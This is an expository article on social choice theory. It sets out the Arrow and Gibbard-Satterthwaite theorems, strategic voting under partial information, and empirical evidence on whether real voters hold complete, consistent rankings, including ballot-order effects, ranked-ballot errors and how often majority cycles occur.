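# Rational voters in social choice theory and the behaviour of real voters

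## What the theorems assume about voters

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a single decision. The standard case is an election, but the same mathematics covers a committee filling a post or countries deciding on a treaty. The subject goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system to the Academy of Sciences in 1770 and the Marquis de Condorcet, among others, criticized it. Its modern form dates from around 1950, when the American economist Kenneth Arrow, instead of comparing voting procedures one at a time, listed the properties a good procedure should have and asked whether any procedure could have them all. Since the 1970s, much of the rest of the theory has come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

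The voters in this literature are idealized. They hold a complete ranking of the options, care only about who wins, and can work out their best ballot from what they know of everyone else's. Real voters depart from each part of this description. As a result, some of the theorems apply less well to real elections, but others do not rely on the parts that real voters contradict.

### Rankings and ballots

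In these theorems, n voters face a set of options, such as the candidates for a post. Each voter has a true ranking of the options from best to worst, and the list of these rankings, one per voter, is the preference profile. A voting rule assigns one winner to every possible set of ballots. Under plurality rule, for example, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, with some fixed way of breaking ties.

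A sincere vote is a ballot that reports the voter's true preferences. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, points out that once voters can misreport, the theorist has to distinguish a voter's true ranking of the options from the ranking on the ballot. The two are easy to confuse because both order the same options. Arrow's theorem concerns the true rankings, while the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns how the true rankings relate to those on the ballots.

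### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* starts from a puzzle that Condorcet published in 1785. In Arrow's version, which uses an example from his own time, three people must choose between disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks cold war, hot war, disarmament, and the third ranks hot war, disarmament, cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each person ranks the options in a consistent order.

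Arrow asked whether any procedure could always produce a proper ranking for the group. Let x Rᵢ y mean that person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y that person i strictly prefers x to y. Arrow called people rational if their rankings satisfy two axioms. Completeness requires that for every pair x and y, either x Rᵢ y or y Rᵢ x. Transitivity requires that if x Rᵢ y and y Rᵢ z, then x Rᵢ z. People who are rational in this sense need not be selfish or clever, and they may rank societies by their own income or by how equal everyone's incomes are.

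A social welfare function, f, takes a preference profile ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ and returns a relation R that stands for the group's preferences, with P for the group's strict preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions on f in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: f accepts every list of n complete and transitive rankings, ties included. Three people and three options already make 2,197 such lists.
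- Social ordering: R is always complete and transitive.
- Weak Pareto: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person d such that, for every profile and every pair, x P_d y implies x P y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone compares x with y in the same way in two profiles, then the group's comparison of x with y is the same in both.

Arrow's theorem is that, with more than two options, no social welfare function satisfies all five.

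Arrow's argument for two people shows how little the theorem assumes. Suppose the group sided with one of them on a pair they disagreed about. Independence would then require it to side with that person on that pair every time, and the remaining conditions would extend this to all other pairs, making the person a dictator. Since the theorem rules out dictators, the group must be indifferent wherever the two disagree. Now let the first person rank x, y, z and the second z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the group does too. They disagree about y and z, so the group is indifferent between those, and by transitivity it must prefer x to z. But they also disagree about x and z, so the group must be indifferent between those as well, which is a contradiction.

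Arrow's theorem is about procedures that work directly on voters' preferences. Arrow set aside what he called the "game aspects" of voting, as Lehtinen (2015) notes in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*. Lehtinen writes the outcome of a procedure that works directly on preferences I as O = A(I), and the outcome of an election as O = V(ω(b, I)), where ω is a theory of how voters behave, given their preferences and their beliefs b. Because the theorem is about A, no discovery about how people vote could refute it. Applying it to actual elections requires the further premise that ballots report what voters prefer. Lehtinen also argues that once voters act strategically, every rule can violate every condition that distinguishes one common procedure from another, so conditions of Arrow's kind are a poor guide to choosing between rules. This is a serious objection to using the theorem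 to choose between rules, but it does not refute the theorem.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that Arrow's difficulty returns, as a problem about honest voting, even when a group only has to choose a winner. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, and Bonanno, in *Misrepresentation of Preferences*, both introduce this second major impossibility result by observing that most elections need only a winner, so Arrow may have asked for too much by requiring a full group ranking.

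Under Borda's points system with four options, each ballot gives three points to the option it ranks first, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. Meir (2016), in *Manipulation and Strategic Voting*, gives an example with three voters. Voters 1 and 2 rank the options b, a, c, d, and voter 3 ranks them a, b, c, d. If all three vote honestly, b beats a by 8 points to 7. But if voter 3 submits the ranking a, c, d, b instead, then a beats b by 7 points to 6, which is the result voter 3 prefers.

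| Option | Points from voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3, honest | Total | Voter 3, false ballot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 + 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| b | 3 + 3 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 1 + 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now a, voter 3's favourite, wins by 7 to 6. In the technical sense, manipulation means casting a false ballot that gives the voter a result they prefer to the one an honest ballot would give. The term implies no moral judgement.

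The example also connects the two theorems. Voter 3 ranked a above b on both ballots and nobody else changed their vote, so every voter's ranking of a against b stayed the same. The winner still changed from b to a, because voter 3 could put c and d between them. A rule that satisfied Arrow's independence condition would not have allowed this. Borda's contemporaries saw the weakness, and Dowding and van Hees (2006) quote his reply to them in *In Praise of Manipulation*: "My scheme is only intended for honest men".

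A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by a false ballot, whatever the others do. In symbols, let f now be a voting rule, Rᵢ the honest ballot of voter i, R′ᵢ any other ballot, and R₋ᵢ the ballots of everyone else. Then f is strategy-proof if there is no voter i and no choice of Rᵢ, R′ᵢ and R₋ᵢ for which

f(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ) Pᵢ f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh give the cleanest statement of the theorem. If a voting rule always elects exactly one of three or more options, and voters may rank the options in any order, then the rule is at least one of dictatorial (one fixed voter's top option wins under every profile), imposing (some option never wins under any profile) or manipulable. In symbols, let A be the set of options and L(A) the set of strict rankings of them. If A has at least three members, and f : L(A)ⁿ → A is strategy-proof (not manipulable)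 and lets every option win under some profile, then there is a voter d such that f(R) is the top option of R_d for every profile R.

Changing the form of the ballot does not avoid this result. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived it from a wider result about game forms, which are games without values attached to the outcomes. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a player at least as well as any other, whatever the other players do. Gibbard proved that only a trivial game form gives every player a dominant strategy for all the values they might hold. The wider result covers ticks, scores and several rounds of voting, provided chance plays no part.

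Some voting rules are strategy-proof if the theorems' premises are relaxed. With only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, since a vote for the option you like less can only help that option. If the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer to their own favourite, as when a street votes on where to put a library, then choosing the median favourite is strategy-proof too. A resident whose favourite site is west of the median can't move the median by asking for one further west. Allowing chance helps only a little. Gibbard later proved that any strategy-proof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ballot or lets only two options win. One such rule draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice.

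The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that in at least one profile, some voter would gain by casting a false ballot. It does not predict that voters will lie, though people often read it that way. Bonanno's notes contain a rule for three voters in which voter 1's top choice gets 1.5 points and each of the others' gets one. Voter 1 can never gain by lying under this rule, but it still counts as manipulable because voters 2 and 3 sometimes can. The theorem also does not imply that a profile with such an opportunity will ever occur. Meir puts the chance of one under plurality, with random rankings, at about 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a million voters. Mossel and Rácz proved that, for any rule not close to a dictatorship or a two-option rule, the share of profiles that can be manipulated shrinks no faster than polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow.

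Manipulation in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is far from the everyday sense of the word, as the 2000 US presidential election shows. In Endriss's stylised version of Florida, 49 per cent of voters rank Bush first, 40 per cent rank Gore first, and 11 per cent rank Nader first, then Gore, then Bush. Bush wins under plurality. The Nader voters could have elected Gore by switching together, but none of them could have done so alone. Dowding and van Hees conclude that honest voting by everyone was almost certainly a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one could have gained by changing only their own vote. A Nader supporter who votes for Gore to affect the result is voting strategically, but this falls outside the theorem, which covers only manipulation by a single voter.

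### Six assumptions

To get from the theorem to a forecast of what people will do, one has to say more about them. The idealised voter is a bundle of six separate assumptions:

1. The voter has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, in the sense of Arrow's two axioms.
2. The voter cares about the result alone, and takes no satisfaction in supporting a favourite and no discomfort in misreporting.
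3. The voter knows the voting rule.
4. The voter knows the other ballots. Complete information is the usual name for this, and it also covers knowing the others' preferences.
5. The voter can calculate without limit. Ten options allow 3,628,800 different strict rankings, and the best of them may be hard to find.
6. It is common knowledge that the others are the same: everyone knows that everyone fits the description, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

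Dowding and van Hees say that a successful manipulator must know their own preferences (the first assumption here), everyone else's (the fourth) and how the rule works (the third). Arrow's theorem uses only the first assumption. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also uses the first, and it defines a gain by the voter's ranking of results. The second assumption is needed only to treat that gain as a motive. A voter who would rather lose than misreport their preferences has the same opportunity to gain by misreporting as anyone else, but doesn't take it.

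The fourth assumption causes a second common confusion, about whether strategy-proofness depends on what voters know. The formal definition covers every possible R₋ᵢ, so under a strategy-proof rule the honest ballot is best whatever the others submit, and a voter can ignore information about their ballots. The confusion comes from definitions of manipulability. *The Geometry of Manipulation*, a quantitative treatment of the theorem, defines a manipulable rule as one that can offer a gain to a voter "who knows the rankings given by other voters". A reader may suppose from this that strategy-proofness also involves knowing the others' ballots, or that a rule becomes strategy-proof when voters lack that knowledge.

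Information matters under the other rules. Take voter 3 in the Borda example again, with the same false ballot a, c, d, b, but suppose that the others rank c, b, a, d and b, c, a, d. An honest ballot would elect b, voter 3's second choice, by 7 points to 6 for c. The false ballot elects c, the third choice, by 7 points to 5. More generally, Blin and Satterthwaite (1977) proved in *On Preferences, Beliefs, and Manipulation within Voting Situations* that under any non-dictatorial procedure, at least one voter's choice of ballot can depend on their beliefs about the others as well as on their preferences. They concluded that one voter can therefore steer another's ballot by planting false beliefs. Most voters have partial information, which lies between these cases.

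Equilibrium results assume the most about voters. A voting equilibrium is a set of ballots, together with the expectations behind them, that no voter has reason to change. Voters can be in equilibrium by accident, without knowing it, but a theorist who offers an equilibrium as a forecast has to explain why voters would reach it. The usual explanation is that they foresee one another's ballots and respond perfectly. When voters are unsure about one another, the standard model draws everyone's preferences at random from a distribution. Meir's *Strategic Voting* describes this distribution as common knowledge, so each voter knows the odds even without knowing the ballots.

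Even all six assumptions can predict very little. Meir's example is a plurality election with three or more voters in which everyone votes for the option that everyone ranks last. No single voter can change the result, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Conitzer and Walsh describe a less absurd case that depends on the sixth assumption. Voters may abandon a popular third candidate because they expect the candidate to do badly. This can happen even if every voter knows that the candidate is popular, as long as nobody knows that the others know.

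The table sets out which claims use which assumptions. It separates each theorem from the forecasts that people build on it.

| Claim | Complete, consistent ranking | Cares only about the result | Knows the rule | Knows the other ballots | Unlimited calculation | Common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow's theorem | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Gibbard-Satterthwaite: an opportunity exists | yes | only to define a gain | no | no | no | no |
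| A given voter will take the opportunity | yes | yes | yes | yes, or a good guess | enough to find the ballot | no |
| Voters will be honest under a strategy-proof rule | yes | yes | yes, and sees that honesty is best | no | no | no |
| Voters will reach a Nash equilibrium | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | in the usual explanation |
| Voters will reach an equilibrium under uncertainty | yes | yes | yes | only the odds | yes | yes |

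The assumption in the fourth row may not hold, because people do not always see that voting honestly is best for them. Every theorem in the table makes the assumption in the first column. Even Arrow's theorem, which assumes nothing about how people vote, assumes that they can rank any two options and do so consistently.

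## Whether voters have a complete and consistent ranking

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem both assume that each voter's ranking is complete and transitive. Gill and Gainous (2002), in *Why Does Voting Get So Complicated?*, call these two properties together "comparability" and list it among the standard assumptions about voters. Their definition also requires that a voter who is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c, be indifferent between a and c. A voter can easily violate this condition by not caring whether a tax rate is 20 or 20.5 per cent, or 20.5 or 21, and so on in small steps, yet caring a good deal whether it is 20 or 30.

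Arrow required the group's ranking to be complete and transitive, and a group's failure to meet that standard is only surprising if its members meet it. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also needs voters to have complete and transitive rankings to define its terms. If a voter prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no ranking on a ballot could be the honest one, and whichever option won, the voter would prefer another.

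### Coherent voters, incoherent majorities

Majority preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's preferences are consistent. In Condorcet's cycle over disarmament, cold war and hot war, each option loses to another by two votes to one, so there is no Condorcet winner (an option that beats each of the others head to head). Conversely, consistent majority preferences do not show that voters' own preferences are consistent, because anyone who fills in a ranked ballot as instructed produces a ranking, whether or not they had one beforehand.

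David McGarvey proved in 1953 that voters with complete and consistent rankings can produce any pattern of majority wins and losses, a result that *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) starts from. Adding two voters can make x beat y without affecting any other pair. One ranks x, then y, then the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest in the reverse order, then x, then y. Both prefer x to y, and their votes cancel out on every other pair.

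### Unstable answers

The political scientist Philip Converse raised the classic doubt about individuals in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared the answers that the same Americans gave to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found only weak correlations between them. He concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and were answering more or less at random. A 1974 article, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, re-examined the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30 per cent of the public had true attitudes, partly on the ground that a real attitude can still produce somewhat different answers on different days.

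Whether voters have a complete and consistent ranking is still disputed. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability?* asks whether survey answers change because citizens lack preferences or because researchers ask bad questions. According to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate*, a trade-press account of the Harvard research, in 53 recent surveys an average of 23.0 per cent of answers changed when the question was repeated. The figure for reported vote choice in a 1948 study in Elmira, New York, was about 22 per cent. The Harvard researchers found neither explanation adequate.

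These figures count less against the theorems than they seem to. The theorems take one ranking per voter at one moment, so they still apply to a voter who changes their mind between interviews. They are harder to apply to a voter whose answer depends on which consideration happens to come to mind. Such a voter has several possible rankings, and there may be no fact about which one belongs in the preference profile.

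### The order of names

Elections are a better test than surveys, because the votes count. Since 1975, California has drawn the letters of the alphabet at random before each election and listed the candidates in that order. For statewide offices, the list then rotates through the 80 Assembly districts, with the top name moving to the bottom each time. The order of the names would not affect how voters with settled rankings vote.

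Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, examined 473 candidates in 80 statewide races from 1978 to 2002. In general elections they detected no effect on major-party candidates, but minor-party candidates gained from being listed first. In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, all types of candidate gained. Being first typically gave major-party candidates two more percentage points of their party's vote, which might have changed the winner in as many as 12 per cent of primaries. Ho and Imai's explanation is that reading the ballot takes effort, so a voter works down the list and stops when the next name no longer seems worth reading.

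Local elections in California carry no party labels. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) examined 29,076 of them between 1995 and 2021 and found that being listed first on the ballot added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the probability of winning. The effect was largest for offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board, and too small to detect for mayors.

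The lottery for ballot order shifts perhaps one or two votes in a hundred, mostly where voters know little. Even those voters may still have a complete ranking, since a ranking can contain ties and a truly indifferent voter can settle a tie by picking the first name. A voter who has never heard of the candidates, however, has made no comparison. Election returns don't distinguish these two voters, although in principle a slight improvement in one candidate would settle the choice for the indifferent voter but might not for the other.

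### Marks on ranked ballots

Ranked ballots are usually a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) studies whether some voters draw a shape on the grid, such as a diagonal line. Alaska rotates the order of the names across its 40 state house districts, so with four candidates a diagonal line produces a different ranking in each of four groups of districts. If a ranking is more common where it matches the diagonal than elsewhere, the difference estimates how many people drew the line. In the 2022 Senate race, the estimate was between 0.6 and 3 per cent of ballots that ranked all four candidates.

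The share looks much larger in surveys. Atsusaka and Kim (2025), in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, asked 1,082 American adults to rank party, race, gender and religion by their importance to their identity. Using a second ranking question with a known right answer, they estimated that about 30 per cent answered at random. Their method assumes that every respondent has a complete and transitive underlying ranking, so it can't test whether people do.

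Some voters mark their ballots in ways the instructions forbid. *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates*, by Parry and Kidd, reports that Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found such marks on 4.8 per cent of ranked ballots. Voters skipped a rank on 2.0 per cent of ballots, ranked one candidate more than once on 2.4 per cent, and gave several candidates the same rank on 0.6 per cent; some ballots had more than one of these errors. In the newest count, *Counting by the Book* (2026), Horowitz found 34,836 ballot records with a repeated candidate and 9,535 with a shared rank in 115 Alaskan contests since 2022.

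Parry and Kidd object to calling all of these errors, and some evidence supports them. In 2022 Bruce Poliquin, a candidate for Congress in Maine, suggested that supporters rank him several times, and nearly one in four did, according to *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* by FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting. Practice with the form matters too. *More Chances, Fewer Problems?* (2026) shows that voided ballots in New York City fell substantially between 2021 and 2025, although they remained more common in less educated districts. If the marks came mainly from people without preferences, practice should have made less difference.

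Short ballots are also poor evidence of missing preferences. New York's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary had 11 candidates and five ranks, so nobody could submit a complete ranking. Voters ranked 3.5 candidates on average, according to FairVote's *New York City cast vote record*, but those who put the front-runner, Andrew Cuomo, first ranked only 2.4. A voter who expects their favourite to reach the final round has little reason to rank anyone else.

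### How often majorities cycle

Michel Regenwetter, Bernard Grofman, A. A. J. Marley and Ilia Tsetlin tested social choice theory against data in *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006). They argued that theorists had greatly overstated the danger of majority cycles, and that in a close contest a sample is more likely to give the wrong majority winner than to show a cycle. Surveys seldom record full rankings, so the researchers had to infer these from other answers. For instance, they used ratings out of 100 and counted a preference only where two ratings differed by more than some threshold. They warned that the majority order can depend on the threshold.

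Ranked ballots need less inference. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, assembled four collections:

| Contests | Number | With a Condorcet winner | Average options | Average voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 1,056 | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 328 | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 | 9* | 33* |

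*Among polls with a Condorcet winner.

When an online poll has no Condorcet winner, the cause may be a tie rather than a cycle, and ties are common among 33 voters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), a survey whose data include sports results and rankings of cities, separates the two cases. In 86 per cent of its elections, one option beats all the others. In another 8 per cent, no option does so, but some option never loses. In the remaining 6 per cent, every option loses to another, which guarantees a cycle. All these counts understate how often the full majority ranking fails, because an election with a Condorcet winner can still have a cycle among the lower options.

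### Random rankings and real ones

Theorists expected more cycles because they assumed that voters' rankings were random. In the impartial culture model, each voter's ranking is drawn independently, and every strict ranking is equally likely. Three voters and three options give 6³ = 216 profiles, of which 12, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle. As the number of voters grows, the chance that no option beats all the others approaches 8.8 per cent for three options, 25 per cent for five and 49 per cent for ten.

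With three options there is a cycle if the contests a against b, b against c and c against a all go the same way round. In this model each contest is a coin toss. Three independent tosses would agree a quarter of the time. But no transitive voter can favour a over b, b over c and c over a at once, which gives each pair of margins a correlation of −1/3, and the probability falls to

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

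Real populations are rarely so evenly balanced. If n voters come from a larger population, chance shifts each margin by about √n votes, while any lean in the population shifts it in proportion to n. Among 10,000 voters, chance shifts a margin by about 100 votes and a 51–49 lean shifts it by 200. Among a million, the figures are 1,000 and 20,000. Cycles therefore occur mainly in near-ties, or where the population's own majorities are cyclic. One of Todd and Volić's two American exceptions looks like a near-tie. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman proved in 2003 that, for three options and very large electorates, any departure from the impartial culture makes cycles less likely unless the population's own majorities are cyclic.

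Majority preferences rarely form a cycle. Voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, cancel out on every pair. Once all such voters have been cancelled, majorities cycle only if the remaining voters fall into three groups, abc, bca and cab (or the three reverse rankings), with no group as large as the other two combined. If politics runs from left to right with b in the middle, nobody ranks b last, so the group cab is empty and majorities can't cycle.

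### Rare cycles and Arrow's theorem

In a 1967 article, the economist Gordon Tullock called Arrow's theorem generally irrelevant, arguing that cycles would seldom matter in large electorates. The ballot data support his forecast, but the theorem concerns what a procedure does with every possible combination of voters' rankings, not how often cycles occur in elections. It also applies to procedures other than majority comparison. Borda's points, for example, never produce a cycle but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. People who write election laws also have to provide for a case like the one in Minneapolis before it happens.

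Arrow's difficulty can also arise without a cycle. In August 2022, Alaska filled a seat in Congress by instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to their next choice. Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin. Without Palin, the same rankings would have elected Begich. The outcome between Begich and Peltola therefore depended on a third candidate, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

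Still, the rarity of cycles weakens Arrow's theorem as an objection to using majority comparison in large elections. When there are no cycles, majority comparison satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. A designer could adopt it with some fallback for cycles and, on the Scottish and American figures, would need the fallback in at most one or two contests in a hundred. But cycles are not rare in every kind of vote. When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, two of them can always gain by taking from the third, so whatever division is proposed, a majority prefers another.

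### Voters with no ranking to report

Voting rules in theory take rankings as input, but election officials receive marked ballots and must apply a further rule to turn the marks into rankings. One Alaskan voter in November 2022 ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. State regulations count a repeated candidate at the highest rank marked and disregard the other marks, while state law makes a ballot inactive after two skipped ranks in a row. If the disregarded marks count as skipped ranks, this ballot expires when Begich is eliminated; otherwise it passes to Palin. Horowitz read the law the second way but found that the official counts fit the first. Horowitz's version of the rules and the version that reproduces the official counts treat 75 ballots differently across the 115 contests, but they elect the same winners.

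Such choices can matter more, as in a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, the other American cycle in Todd and Volić's data. Officials declared the wrong winner because of a wrong software setting for one class of mismarked ballots. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) documents how much these rules differ between American jurisdictions. Some ballots are ambiguous. In Parry and Kidd's example, a voter ranks B first, D second and A fifth out of five candidates, leaving C and E unranked. The voter may see A as a distant third choice, or may be sure that A is worst but unable to choose between C and E. The count treats A as the third choice either way.

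A voter with a partial ranking may have more than one sincere ballot. Suppose someone prefers a to b but has no view of c. The ballots abc, acb and cab all respect that preference, so they are equally sincere, and the choice among them may decide the winner. Only a ballot that ranks b above a is plainly false. Allowing such voters does not avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, because the voting rule must still handle electorates in which everyone has a complete ranking, and the theorem applies there. But advice to vote honestly no longer identifies a single ballot. Some work on the design of voting rules starts from people's choices instead of their preferences, but choices that change with the order of the names are no more reliable a starting point.

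## What a voter must know and work out in order to gain

In Meir's Borda election, voter 3 can elect their favourite, a, by submitting the false ballot a, c, d, b. If the others vote differently, the same ballot can elect c, voter 3's third choice. When voters 1 and 2 both submit b, a, c, d, voter 3 must rank a first and b last for a to beat b outright. The only other ballot that does this is a, d, c, b, which can also elect c if the others vote differently.

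| Ballots of voters 1 and 2 | Honest: a, b, c, d | False: a, c, d, b | False: a, d, c, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d (both) | b wins | a wins | a wins |
| c, b, a, d and b, c, a, d | b wins | c wins | c wins |

An honest ballot elects b in both rows, so a forecast that b will win doesn't tell voter 3 which row applies.

### Lies that carry no risk

*Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) represents a voter's knowledge by an information set, which lists every combination of the others' ballots that the voter thinks possible. A false ballot dominates the honest one if it gives the voter at least as good a result in every combination on the list and a better result in at least one. If voter 3's list consists of the two rows above, neither false ballot dominates the honest one. With complete information, the list has a single entry, and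 a dominating false ballot is then a manipulation in the sense of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

A voter who knows nothing about the other ballots never has a dominating lie, meaning a false ballot that never gives the voter a worse result than an honest one and sometimes gives a better one, under Borda's rule or any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. The same holds for every rule that awards points by place on the ballot, including plurality, if there are at least 6(m − 2) other voters, where m is the number of options. With four options, that means at least twelve other voters.

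Under most rules, a voter who learns only who is ahead still has no insincere vote that dominates the sincere one. A plurality voter who hears only that b leads cannot rule out that their own favourite is level with b, in which case deserting the favourite would give up the chance to elect them. But if the voter also learns the scores, and sees that their favourite is forty votes behind while their second choice is level with the leader, they lose nothing by switching to the second choice.

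Reijngoud and Endriss (2012) classified polls by what they publish, from every ballot to only the winner's name. More detailed information can only add opportunities to lie without risk. If a lie is never worse than an honest vote and sometimes better across all the possibilities a voter considers, the same is true within at least one of the smaller sets into which further information divides them. This matters most in committees, where one ballot can easily decide the result. *Information Complexity of Strategic Voting* (Palguta, 2011) simulated small committees and found that even a slight loss of information about colleagues' votes sharply reduced a member's ability to manipulate, and under some rules removed it.

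These results suggest that a chair can discourage lying by keeping the scores secret. But they apply to a voter who refuses all risk, and many voters would accept a small chance of a worse result for a large chance of a better one.

### Lies that pay on average

Suppose voter 3 values a win by a at 1, by b at u and by c at 0, and gives the first row of the table probability p. An honest ballot yields u in either row, while the false ballot yields p on average, so voter 3 gains by lying whenever p is greater than u. Voters must therefore be nearly certain about the others' ballots if they find b almost as good as a, but need very little evidence if they find b hardly better than c.

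d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced a weaker kind of strategy-proofness, strategy-proofness in expectation, which they called ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility. A rule satisfies it, for given beliefs, if voting honestly maximizes each voter's expected utility when the others vote honestly too, for every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. Equivalently, for every number k, an honest ballot must give the voter the best chance that one of their k favourite options wins. A voter may still gain by voting dishonestly in some profiles, as long as the voter doesn't expect to gain on average.

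Majumdar and Sen (2004), in *Ordinally Bayesian Incentive Compatible Voting Rules*, proved that many rules meet this standard if each voter thinks every ranking by the others is equally likely. They also proved that only a dictatorship meets it for almost all other beliefs in which the voters' rankings are independent of one another.

*Incentive-compatible voting rules with positively correlated beliefs* (Bhargava, Majumdar and Sen, 2015) uses a two-voter example to show why the impossibility returns. Voter 1 ranks *a* first and cares about almost nothing except whether *a* wins, so voter 1 wants the ballot that makes *a* most likely to win. If voter 1's true ranking is *abc*, honesty is best only if the ballot *abc* makes *a* at least as likely to win as the ballot *acb* does. If the true ranking is *acb*, honesty is best only if *acb* makes *a* at least as likely to win as *abc* does. Voter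 1's beliefs about voter 2 are the same in both cases, so *a* must be equally likely to win with either ballot.

Now take a rule under which voter 1's ballot abc elects a against the ballots abc, bca and cab, while acb elects a against bac and bca. Writing p for voter 1's probabilities, and cancelling p(bca) from both sides, equality requires

p(abc) + p(cab) = p(bac).

Hardly any belief satisfies this equation, and the slightest change to one that does will break it. So for almost every belief, the rule is safe from manipulation only if abc and acb elect a against the same ballots of voter 2. When voter 1 thinks all six ballots equally likely, they need only elect a against the same number of ballots, which is why so many rules are safe under that belief. Other pairs of rankings impose similar restrictions, and only a dictatorship satisfies them all.

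Relaxing the standard to strategy-proofness in expectation brings no new rules even where good strategy-proof ones exist, as when the residents of a street vote on where to put a library. Mishra's *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in restricted domains* covers such cases as well as the one where voters may rank the options in any order. It proves that, for almost all independent beliefs, a rule that is strategy-proof in expectation is fully strategy-proof if it also satisfies a mild condition, roughly that a winner still wins after a voter moves it up one place.

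The designer of a voting rule rarely knows what voters believe. In 2011 Andrew McLennan therefore asked for a rule that makes honesty best for any voter who thinks the others each draw a ranking independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. This assumption suits large elections, where a voter does not know the others individually. McLennan allowed the rule to use chance, but required it to treat all voters alike and never to elect an option if everyone prefers some other one. The only such rule is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice.

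McLennan's proof uses the same kind of equality as the two-voter example. Take two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbours, x and y. If honesty is best for voters with either ranking, then every option except x and y must have the same chance of winning whichever of the two rankings a voter submits. That chance is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up the voter's belief. Two polynomials agree for every belief only if they agree term by term, and each term stands for one possible collection of the others' ballots. The equality therefore holds for every collection separately, just as if the voter knew the ballots, so the voter's uncertainty does not help the designer.

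*Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2015) replaces McLennan's efficiency condition with a much weaker one. For each option, the rule must elect that option with probability at least 1 − ε in at least one profile where every ballot ranks it first. Even then, every option's chance of winning must lie within a constant multiple of ε of its chance under random dictatorship.

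Two exceptions remain. Majumdar and Roy (2021), in *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules*, found further acceptable rules when there are only two voters and the rule may use chance. The other exception arises when voters treat their own ranking as evidence about everyone else's. Voter 1's beliefs about voter 2 then depend on whether voter 1's ranking is abc or acb, and the two inequalities no longer combine into an equation. Bhargava and colleagues studied voters who think the others are more likely to all have the same top k options as they do than to all have any other set of k at the top. They showed that a large class of rules, including versions of Borda's, is strategy-proof in expectation for some beliefs of this kind, and remains so if those beliefs change slightly. The designer still has to know roughly which beliefs the voters hold. Majumdar and Sen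 (2021), in *Robust incentive compatibility of voting rules with positively correlated beliefs*, proved that the only efficient rules that make honesty best for all beliefs of this kind are dictatorships.

### Beliefs in round numbers

McLennan's argument depends on voters who might hold any belief, including the belief that an option has 33.3334 per cent support. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018), in *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, assume instead that people think in round numbers. In their model a belief is α-coarse if every probability in it is a multiple of some step, such as one percentage point, that is no smaller than α.

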